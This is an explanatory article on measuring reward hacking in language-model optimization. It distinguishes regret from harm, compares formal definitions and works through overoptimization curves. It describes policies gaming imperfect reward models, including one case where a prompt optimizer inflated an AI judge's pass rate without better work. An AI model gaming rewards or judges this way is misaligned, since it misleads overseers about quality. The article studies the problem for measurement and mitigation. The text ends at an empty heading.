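# Separating regret from harm when measuring reward hacking in experiments

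## The experiment and the levels against which failure is measured

Reward hacking means raising an imperfect score by exploiting its errors. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Much of the current research on reward hacking concerns language models. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The reward model makes mistakes, and searching for high scores tends to find answers that it overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the usual symptoms as repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people dislike.

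To measure how much damage this does, experimenters need a second, better score and something to compare the final model with. The choice of comparison matters because a model can end up far short of what was possible and still be better than it was before optimization, or it can end up worse than it was. Researchers use "reward hacking" and "overoptimization" for both outcomes.

### How an overoptimization experiment works

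The experiment starts from a policy, which gives the probability of each possible output for each input. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is an answer. The policy before optimization is called the reference policy, and it is usually a model that has already learned to imitate good human answers.

The proxy reward is the imperfect score that the experimenters optimize. The gold reward is a better score that stands in for what they want, and they use it only to evaluate answers. In the common version of the design, they sample pairs of answers from the reference policy, use the gold reward to label the better answer in each pair, and train the proxy on those labels. They then optimize the policy against the proxy with increasing strength, saving a copy at each stage. Finally, they compute each copy's average gold reward over a set of prompts. The optimizer has no access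 to the gold reward, so any improvement in it must come from optimizing the proxy. Overoptimization is optimizing the proxy past the point where the gold reward stops rising.

Human judges would be the natural gold standard, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used them in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The researchers optimized summarization models to varying degrees against a reward model and asked paid labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labelers' preferences.

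Such measurements take a lot of human labor. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time for the training data alone. Individual judgments are also noisy, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Estimating a preference rate near one half with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 judgments, and a curve needs that many at every strength of optimization. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model, and researchers still do this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, for instance, use a gold model with 70 billion parameters and train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

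A gold model is cheaper than human comparisons, and it also gives each answer a number instead of only a preference between two answers. Numbers can be averaged and subtracted. But the experiment stipulates that the gold model is correct, so it does not measure the model's errors about what people want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues state. In mathematics or programming, a proof checker or a test suite can supply the gold reward instead of a learned model.

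### Two optimizers and one measure of distance

Experimenters usually apply one of two optimizers. The first, best-of-n, draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it needs no training and takes little compute to study. When n is 1, best-of-n is the same as the reference policy, and a larger n means stronger optimization.

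Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. After many rounds, the model may produce answers that the reference policy would almost never give. Developers therefore often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

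The penalty requires a measure of how far the policy has moved, and the standard one is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). For a policy π and a reference policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

To calculate the KL divergence, experimenters take each answer the optimized policy produces, divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many answers and prompts, measured in nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0. At 1 nat, the optimized policy's answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the reference policy. A divergence budget is the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the experimenters allow.

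Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. A model has two possible answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time. Suppose the proxy ranks them correctly. Best-of-4 then returns the bad answer only when all four draws are bad, which happens one time in 16. The good answer's probability rises from 1/2 to 15/16 and the bad answer's falls from 1/2 to 1/16, so the divergence is (15/16) log (15/8) + (1/16) log (1/8), or about 0.46 nats. The good answer's probability can at most double, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

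Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers treat as the exact divergence of best-of-n, is an upper bound. In the two-answer example with n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats, while the true value is 0.69. The formula is close to the true value when every answer is very improbable, as is normal for long texts, and much less close when the model has only a few likely answers.

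KL divergence measures only how far a policy is from the reference policy. Two policies can be equally far from it even if one earns a much higher gold reward than the reference policy and the other a much lower one, so judging a run requires looking at the gold reward.

### The levels on the gold scale

Four levels of gold reward matter. The first is the gold reward of the reference policy, where the run starts. The second is the peak, the highest gold reward the policy reaches during optimization, including the starting point, so the peak can never be below the start. The third is the gold reward of the final policy, when the experimenters stop the run. The fourth is the gold reward of a benchmark from outside the run, typically a gold-trained policy, meaning one optimized directly on the gold reward. A laboratory with a gold model can easily produce such a benchmark, since the model can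 score as many answers as the optimizer needs. With human judges, producing one would rarely be affordable.

The zero of the gold scale is arbitrary. Training a reward model on comparisons determines only the differences between its scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its predictions. Every useful quantity here is therefore a difference between two levels, and setting the reference policy's level to 0 is convenient.

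- Realised gain, g: the gold reward of the final policy minus that of the reference policy.
- Achievable gain, G: the gold reward of the benchmark policy minus that of the reference policy.
- Regret: achievable gain minus realised gain, G − g.
- Harm: the amount by which the final policy's gold reward lies below that of the reference policy, and zero if it does not. In symbols, max(0, −g).
- Decline from the peak: the highest gold reward reached during optimization minus the final gold reward.

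Regret is a term from decision theory. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected true reward of a comparator policy minus that of the policy under study. The definition does not involve the starting model, so regret does not imply that anything got worse. The experimenters choose the comparator, and a more demanding one raises both G and the regret without changing the harm.

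### How regret and harm are linked

The definitions give a simple identity. If the realised gain g is zero or positive, harm is zero and the regret G − g is at most G. If g is negative, harm equals −g, and the regret is

G − g = G + harm,

which is more than G. Regret therefore exceeds the achievable gain exactly when there is harm, and the excess is the harm:

harm = max(0, regret − G).

A regret figure alone therefore cannot show whether a model got worse. With a regret of 1.2, the model improved by 0.4 if the achievable gain was 1.6, but ended 0.3 below its start if the achievable gain was 0.9. Interpreting the decline from the peak likewise requires knowing the gain at the peak. A fall of 0.6 leaves the model better than it began if the peak gain was 1.0, but worse if the peak gain was 0.5.

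Suppose a run starts at 0, peaks at 1.0 and ends at 0.4, while a gold-trained policy reaches 1.6. A second run is identical up to the peak but ends at −0.3.

| Quantity | Run ending at 0.4 | Run ending at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable gain | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Realised gain | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Decline from the peak | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Regret | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Harm | 0 | 0.3 |

The first run has a large regret and a visible decline but no harm, because its final policy is better than the starting model. In the second run, the regret of 1.9 exceeds the achievable gain of 1.6 by 0.3, which is the harm.

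Both runs peaked at 1.0 while the benchmark was 1.6, so each already had a regret of 0.6 before it began to decline, and no stopping rule could have removed it. In general, regret is the gap between the benchmark and the peak plus the decline from the peak, which comes to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 in the first run and 0.6 + 1.3 = 1.9 in the second. Treating the first run's entire regret of 1.2 as loss from optimizing too long overstates that loss by a factor of two.

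Regret grows by 0.7 between the two endings. The first 0.4 cancels the gain, and the remaining 0.3 is harm. Regret rises at the same rate on both sides of the starting level, so a plot of regret has no kink where the optimized model becomes worse than the original. The plot needs a line at G to show that point.

### The same faulty proxy with and without harm

A single proxy can produce both kinds of ending. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) constructs a model with only five possible answers, so every average can be computed exactly, without sampling noise.

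| Answer | Probability at the start | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly accurate for the common answers but badly wrong for the two rare ones, which it ranks highest. True reward serves as the gold reward here, and the starting policy's average true reward is 0.3085.

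Wahi applies three optimizers. The first, a stand-in for flexible training, multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ × proxy reward) and rescales, with a larger λ meaning stronger optimization. True reward rises to about 0.666, then falls to 0.398 at λ = 20, where the sweep stops. This is a decline of 0.27 but no harm, because true reward is still well above its starting level. The second, a stand-in for rewriting the prompt within a limited budget, ends at 0.603, also well above the start. The third, best-of-n, peaks at about 0.680 and then falls towards 0.100, because with enough draws answer e is nearly always drawn and selected. In the limit, the harm is about 0.21.

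With Wahi's probabilities, true reward peaks at best-of-8. Best-of-86 is still slightly better than the starting policy, and best-of-87 is slightly worse. If the benchmark is the policy that always returns answer c, which has a true reward of 0.9, the achievable gain is 0.5915. The regret of best-of-n also passes 0.5915 between n = 86 and n = 87, as the identity requires. The reweighted policy at λ = 20 has a regret of 0.50, which is below the achievable gain.

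Wahi chose to end the sweep at λ = 20. At λ = 30, the same formula gives a true reward of about 0.25, which is below the starting level, so the sweep doesn't show that reweighting is safer than best-of-n. The final policy is the most arbitrary of the four levels because it depends on when the experimenter stopped, and a finding of "no harm" applies only to the range of optimization tested.

Regret also depends on the choice of benchmark. Best-of-8 guided by the proxy has a regret of 0.22 against the policy that always returns answer c, and 0.12 against best-of-8 guided by the true reward, which averages about 0.80. Both figures are valid, but the larger one includes the roughly 0.10 that best-of-8 loses even when guided by the true reward.

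### Why the difference matters

Regret indicates whether a better method was available, so high regret is a reason to collect more preference data, train a better proxy or stop earlier, depending on where the regret arose. Harm matters when deciding whether to deploy the optimized model at all. A developer can normally keep using the reference policy, so that decision depends on whether the realised gain is positive or negative. In the run that ends at 0.4, the gain is positive, so a regret of 1.2 is not a reason to return to the reference policy.

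The two can also point in opposite directions. Suppose a task leaves little room for improvement, with an achievable gain of 0.1, and the optimized policy ends at −0.05. The regret is only 0.15, an eighth of the regret in the run that ended at 0.4. By regret this is much the better outcome of the two, and yet here the developer should keep the old model. (All of this presumes that the gold reward is a fair guide to what users want.)

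Research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to discover, has separated regret from harm for years. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the baseline is the strategy a company already follows. The learner has to minimize its regret while keeping its performance from dropping more than a set fraction below that baseline. The second requirement is needed because a learner can have low regret in the long run and still do worse than the old strategy for a long time while it tries different options.

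## Where formal definitions draw the line

A run whose gold reward starts at 0, peaks at 1.0 and ends at 0.4 is reward hacking under some formal definitions, because the gold reward fell while the proxy reward rose. Other definitions exclude it because the final policy is still better than the starting model.

To compare the definitions in one notation, let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its average proxy reward. In an experiment, the gold reward stands in for the true reward.

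### Two policies ranked in opposite order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

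Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it gives nothing for the kitchen, because a plan with a higher proxy score never cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but has a lower true reward (1 versus 2).

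A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although their combined true value is only 2.5.

These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, which gives eight possible policies. If the robot can choose at random whether to clean each room, even the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom becomes hackable. A robot that cleans each room with probability 0.5 has a proxy reward of 1.0 and a true reward of 1.5. Raising the attic's probability to 0.6 and lowering the kitchen's to 0.3 increases the proxy reward to 1.1 but reduces the true reward to 1.4.

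Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The reason is that average reward is linear: it is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Stochastic policies can vary these frequencies continuously, so each reward function amounts to a direction in which to shift them. Unless the two directions coincide, some small shift raises one average reward and lowers the other. The result still holds for policies that come close to maximizing the proxy, because small shifts in every direction remain possible. Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite lists of policies, under a minor extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original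 theorem.

Hackability is a property of two reward functions, and it does not imply that any optimizer will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for a related reason. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which is enough to make the proxy hackable but is not a concern. Later accounts sometimes overstate what the definition requires. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says the definition covers cases where optimizing the proxy strictly decreases true performance.

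Hackability is closer to regret than to harm. Suppose the gold reward rises throughout a run, but the final policy has a higher proxy reward and a lower gold reward than a policy trained on the gold reward. The proxy and gold rewards put these two policies in opposite order, so the proxy is hackable even though the gold reward never fell during training.

### A threshold at the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition of reward hacking must specify what makes a reward function a reasonable proxy and how bad the result must be. They use a base policy to answer both questions, and it serves as the reference policy π₀.

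A reasonable proxy, on their account, correlates with the true reward on the behavior of the reference policy. Let R̂ and R be the proxy and true rewards for a single action in a given situation, and let σ̂ and σ be their standard deviations under π₀. The requirement is

average over π₀ of [(R̂ − Ĵ(π₀)) / σ̂] × [(R − J(π₀)) / σ] = r, with r > 0.

This excludes a reward such as R̂ = −R. Optimizing it would lower the true reward, but it was never a proxy for anything the designers wanted. A proxy and the true reward may still differ by any amount in situations the reference policy rarely reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues think this matches how designers work, because designers imagine typical behavior and choose a reward that suits it. In one of their test environments, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long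 as the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do.

Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimized for such a proxy satisfies

J(π) < J(π₀).

The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy, which is equivalent to harm being greater than zero. In the traffic simulator, optimizing average speed leads the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flows freely, but the cars on the ramps stop completely, and the true reward drops far below that of human-like driving.

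Laidlaw and colleagues would not necessarily call it hacking if a language model's answers turn out mediocre after optimization but not obviously bad. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) adds that optimizing a proxy is unlikely to maximize the true reward exactly, and that a policy reasonably close to optimal is probably fine. These arguments show that the threshold should be somewhere below the optimum, but not that it should be as low as the reference policy, where a model that captures 1% of the achievable gain passes as easily as one that captures 99%. The argument for using the reference policy as the threshold is practical, since designers whose optimized policy is worse than the reference may be better off using the reference. This is a good reason to use that threshold when deciding whether to deploy a policy, but a weaker one when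 judging whether training worked well.

Wahi's model with five possible answers shows how the two conditions combine. Under its starting probabilities, the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.93, so the proxy easily meets the correlation condition. The policy that maximizes the proxy always returns answer e and earns less true reward than the starting policy, so the proxy is hackable. Best-of-8 with the same proxy earns more true reward than the starting policy, so it does not count as hacking.

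*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. When a policy scores higher than the reference on the proxy but lower on the true reward, the two rewards rank that policy and the reference in opposite order. Many other pairs of policies are also ranked in opposite order, even though neither policy falls below the reference on the true reward.

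### A fall between two checkpoints

Wahi uses a definition that needs no reference policy. If π_t is the policy saved at step t, the characteristic event of overoptimization is

Ĵ(π_{t+1}) > Ĵ(π_t) and J(π_{t+1}) < J(π_t).

Unlike hackability, this describes something that happened during a run. It also depends on when the experimenters saved copies of the policy. If they kept only the first and last policies of the run that ends at 0.4, they would see the gold reward rise from 0 to 0.4 and find no event. If they saved many copies, sampling noise alone would make about half of the steps look like falls once the gold reward had levelled off, so a single fall means little unless it is larger than the measurement error.

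Wahi acknowledges that the definition misses exploits that were present from the beginning and exploits that raise the proxy without changing quality. In one example of the second kind, an automatic procedure was revising a prompt to get higher scores from an AI judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual task, did not change. Because quality did not fall between steps, this measure records no harm, even though the score had stopped tracking the quality of the work.

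Other definitions cover such cases by comparing the two rewards directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the start of hacking at the step where the proxy reward separates from a cleaner score and a known shortcut becomes common among high-scoring answers. Both conditions need a cutoff, so the procedure tries 12 pairs and takes the step that comes up most often. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a much looser criterion, under which hacking occurs if the proxy far exceeds the true reward for some action in some situation. Answer e, which the proxy overrates most in Wahi's model, meets that criterion before any optimization.

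### Weak, strong and catastrophic Goodhart

Reward hacking is often treated as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. This distinction differs from the one between regret and harm, though the two sound similar.

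In their model, the measure M equals the goal G plus an error ξ. Optimizing means keeping only the options whose M exceeds a rising threshold. Goodhart's law is weak if the correlation between M and G among the remaining options goes to zero, and strong if it becomes negative.

Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random pick has an average goal value of 0.5. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, the average goal value of the selected options rises and then levels off, which is the weak form. If the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the average rises and then drops sharply back to 0.5. At extreme scores, nearly all of the score comes from the error, which is independent of the goal, so selecting on it is no better or worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form, and by "harmful" they mean worse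 than stopping earlier. In the terms used so far, the goal value declines from its peak but there is no harm.

Harm requires the errors to depend on the goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but extreme errors are more common where the goal value is lower. Selection then favors options with low goal values, and the average goal value falls without limit.

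*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more utility than the base model, even under a KL penalty. "Catastrophic" here includes a policy that ends exactly at the base model's level, where regret equals the whole achievable gain and harm is zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then redefined the terms. Under their definitions, the law is benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong only if optimization drives the goal to its minimum. The independent power-law case therefore moves from strong to weak. In their example of the strong form, the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and errors tend to be large when the goal is small. Optimization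 drives the average goal from 1 towards 0, which is harm as well as decline.

### The verdicts on the two runs

The table applies these definitions to the runs that end at 0.4 and −0.3, on the assumption that the proxy reward rose throughout, the proxy correlates with the gold reward under the reference policy, and the experimenters saved copies at the start, peak and end. The two versions of Goodhart's law concern the limit as optimization increases without bound, so for them the table uses each run's final level in place of the limit.

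| Definition | Run ending at 0.4 | Run ending at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Hackable | Hackable |
| Wahi, between checkpoints | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Strong | Strong |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Weak | Weak, unless −0.3 is the lowest possible gold reward |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Not hacking | Hacking |

Only the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues reliably separates the two runs, because only that definition has a boundary at the starting level. No definition's classification of a run depends on how far the gold reward fell from its peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a normalised drop height for measuring that fall.

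### Choosing the baseline

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) identify a weakness in Laidlaw's definition, which sets its threshold at a reference policy. That policy is a free parameter that someone has to choose, and it may already be quite good, so performing worse than it need not be detrimental.

The two runs show how much the choice matters. Suppose an earlier model that had not yet learned to imitate good answers has a gold reward of −1.0, and the developer's previous release has a gold reward of 0.7.

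| Baseline | Run ending at 0.4 | Run ending at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, −1.0 | 1.4 above | 0.7 above |
| Starting model, 0 | 0.4 above | 0.3 below |
| Previous release, 0.7 | 0.3 below | 1.0 below |

Neither run failed when compared with the earlier model, but both failed when compared with the previous release. Regret is 1.2 for one run and 1.9 for the other in every row, because changing the reference shifts the achievable and realised gains by the same amount. A report of both regret and harm therefore needs to name two comparison policies.

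Changing the reference policy also affects whether a proxy meets the correlation requirement in Laidlaw's definition. Suppose a second round of optimization in Wahi's model begins from a policy that returns only answers c, d and e. The proxy ranks those three in the reverse order of their true reward, so the correlation is negative and the proxy no longer meets the requirement. The definition would then not count any fall in true reward as hacking, however large.

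For an experiment on optimization, the natural baseline is the fine-tuned model from which the run started. Everything except the optimization is the same, so any difference is due to it. Laidlaw and colleagues use this baseline for language models. However, it makes results from different laboratories hard to compare, because optimization can easily improve a poorly fine-tuned model and easily damage a very good one.

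The previous release is a better baseline for judging whether an update will leave users worse off. But it may differ from the new model in size and training data, so a shortfall against it does not show that reward hacking was the cause. The baseline also changes with each release, so a developer who accepts a loss of up to 5% each time could be at about 60% of the original level after ten releases without exceeding that limit.

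Human practice is a sensible baseline where the system would take over work people do now. In the traffic simulator, the base policy follows a common model of human driving. Marklund and colleagues also mention Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to use the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. It is hard to choose which humans to compare against, since a medical chatbot might compare well with what patients find on their own and badly with a specialist.

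Marklund and colleagues prefer to use the value attained if nobody deploys the system as the baseline. This suits an agent that acts on its surroundings, because those surroundings keep changing without it and may even keep improving. The baseline is harder to apply to the usual overoptimization experiment, because a reward model can't score an answer that nobody wrote. Researchers would have to measure how users fare with and without the system.

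They also object that a single baseline provides no scale, so a policy just below it gets the same verdict as one far below it. A robot that knocks over a vase has done worse than no robot, but hardly caused a catastrophe. They therefore add a lower level, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

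V ≤ V₀ − η (V₀ − V⊥),

where V₀ is the value without the system and V⊥ is the orthogonal value. In their grid-world example, V₀ is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favorable starting state and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make. V⊥ is 0. An agent that achieves 7.0 has undone about a tenth of that value, and one that achieves 3.9 has undone half.

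## The gold-reward curve: falling from the peak and falling below the start

As a policy moves away from the reference policy, its gold reward typically rises and then falls. The fall becomes harm only once gold reward drops below its starting level, which can be much further from the reference policy than the peak.

### How Gao and colleagues measured the curve

Gao and colleagues built the experiment that much later work copies. Their gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. In most experiments the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers used the gold model to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two even smaller proxies that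 did little better than chance. Proxies of any size also stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

After the experiments, the researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A policy's average gold score is therefore its realised gain in standard deviations, and an average below 0 is harm.

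The curve is smooth only because it averages over many prompts. Gold scores on a single prompt are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the first answer drawn was a ramble about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which scored 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a tornado, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, which scored 0.55. The proxy score rose at each step.

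Gao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to that average for each optimizer. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the formulas are

best-of-n: gold reward = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b log d).

The researchers estimated a and b separately for each optimizer. For best-of-n, both vary with proxy size, but for reinforcement learning one value of a fits proxies of all sizes. The term with b produces the eventual fall. Larger proxies have a smaller b, so their curves peak later and higher.

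The best-of-n formula is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right close to the start. They kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

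### From the peak back to the start

The formulas also imply where each curve returns to its starting level, which Gao and colleagues do not work out. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/2b, with a gain of a²/4b. (One figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The gold reward returns to zero when a − bd = 0, at d = a/b. This is twice the peak distance and, since KL divergence is the square of d, four times the KL divergence at the peak.

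For reinforcement learning, the gold reward's slope is a − b − b log d, which is zero at the peak, where log d = a/b − 1. The gold reward returns to zero when log d = a/b. The two logarithms differ by 1, so the reward returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times the peak distance and e² (about 7.4) times the peak divergence.

Neither ratio depends on a or b, so a better proxy moves the peak and the return outwards by the same factor. The table shows how much of the peak gain remains under each formula at different distances.

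| KL divergence as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 3 | 46% | 78% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 6 | −110% | 26% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

The decline between the peak and the return point is not harm. At three times the divergence at the peak, a best-of-n policy has lost more than half of its gain but is still better than the reference policy. Past the return point, losses grow quickly, and at six times the peak's divergence the policy is further below the start than the peak was above it.

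A best-of-n curve that peaks at 3 nats (n of about 54) returns to its starting value at 12 nats (n of about 440,000). The second figure extrapolates the fit, since Gao and colleagues tested only up to n = 60,000, where this curve would still have about a third of its peak gain. A curve would have to peak by about n = 32 to return to its starting value within the range they tested.

In practice, the gold reward falls back to its starting level much more easily with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling, even though the KL divergence has to grow by a larger multiple after the peak. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps would then be back at its starting level after about 2,700. A developer could easily train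 for 1,700 steps too many, but is unlikely to draw 8,000 times too many samples by accident.

Every formula that Gao and colleagues tried puts the return to zero at between 4 and 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, they also tried d(a − b d^γ), where γ is a further parameter to estimate. This curve returns to zero at (1 + γ)^(1/γ) times the peak distance. That multiple is 2 when γ is 1 and approaches e as γ approaches 0, and the best fits had small values of γ. Another candidate, d(a − b log(1 + d)), also gives a multiple between 2 and e. Squaring these distance multiples gives the range of 4 to 7.4 for divergence.

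However, all of these formulas let the gold reward fall without limit, which is impossible with real answers. With enough draws, best-of-n picks the answer with the highest proxy score every time, so the gold reward stops changing. The curve may level off before it falls back to the starting level, or cross that level sooner than the formula implies. In Wahi's model with five possible answers, best-of-n peaks at n = 8 and returns to the starting level at about n = 86. By the usual formula for best-of-n, the divergence rises from 1.2 to 3.5 nats between those points, a factor of 2.9 instead of 4.

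*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports curves that hardly fall at all. The experiment optimized policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models, measured in standard deviations. Under best-of-n, it showed no rise followed by a fall up to n = 256, or about 4.5 nats. If the formula of Gao and colleagues applied and the peak lay beyond that point, the gold reward would take more than 200 million draws to return to its starting value.

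In the reinforcement learning runs, the gold reward rose and then levelled off, falling from its peak by only 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations. When the policy and the proxy were both Qwen models, the gold reward rose from about 0.5 before training to 1.67 after 600 steps. Its decline from the peak was 0.03, about a fortieth of the realised gain, so these runs were far from harm. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty.

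### Normalised drop height

A decline of 0.03 standard deviations on one task is hard to compare with a decline of 5 points on another. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski and colleagues, proposes a common scale. It sets the true reward of the worst possible policy to 0 and that of the best possible policy to 1. The normalised drop height is then

highest true reward at any strength of optimization − true reward at full strength.

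(The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make every drop negative, but drops are positive in the text.) A drop height of 0.2 means the policy lost a fifth of the range between worst and best.

The two runs described earlier both start at 0 and peak at 1.0, but one ends at 0.4 and the other at −0.3. If the best possible policy earns 1.6 and the worst −2.4, the range is 4, and both runs start at 0.60 and peak at 0.85 on the normalised scale. The first ends at 0.70, a drop of 0.15, and the second at 0.525, a drop of 0.325. The second drop includes harm only because the run ended below its starting value of 0.60, and the drop height does not record that starting value.

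The scale also requires knowing the worst and best policies. Karwowski and colleagues could compute them because they used small artificial problems, such as moving across a grid of cells or through a branching tree. For a language model, nobody knows the lowest possible gold reward, and a lower value would make every drop smaller on this scale even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

To find out how common drops are, the researchers varied the type and size of the problem, how heavily it discounts later rewards, and how many of the rewards are zero. For each problem, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from nearly accurate to unrelated. Optimizing each proxy at a range of strengths produced 30,400 data points, 19.3% of which showed a drop.

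That figure counts any drop above zero, and small drops are far more common than large ones. In follow-up experiments on how drops vary with the number of states in a problem, the average drop, estimated from fitted lines, was only 2% to 3% of the range.

The 19.3% figure does not measure how often optimization did harm. With no optimization, the policy in these experiments chooses actions uniformly at random, and the researchers did not report how many final policies did worse than that. They considered four other measures of the same effect in an appendix. One uses a policy trained on the true reward as a comparison, but none uses the starting policy.

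A policy that ends below its starting reward must also have fallen from its peak, so harm occurred in at most 19.3% of cases, and possibly in none. Even an exact count would be weak evidence about language models, because a random starting policy performs so poorly that it has little room to get worse. A fine-tuned language model already gives sensible answers before optimization, so its performance can fall much further.

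### Four shapes of curve

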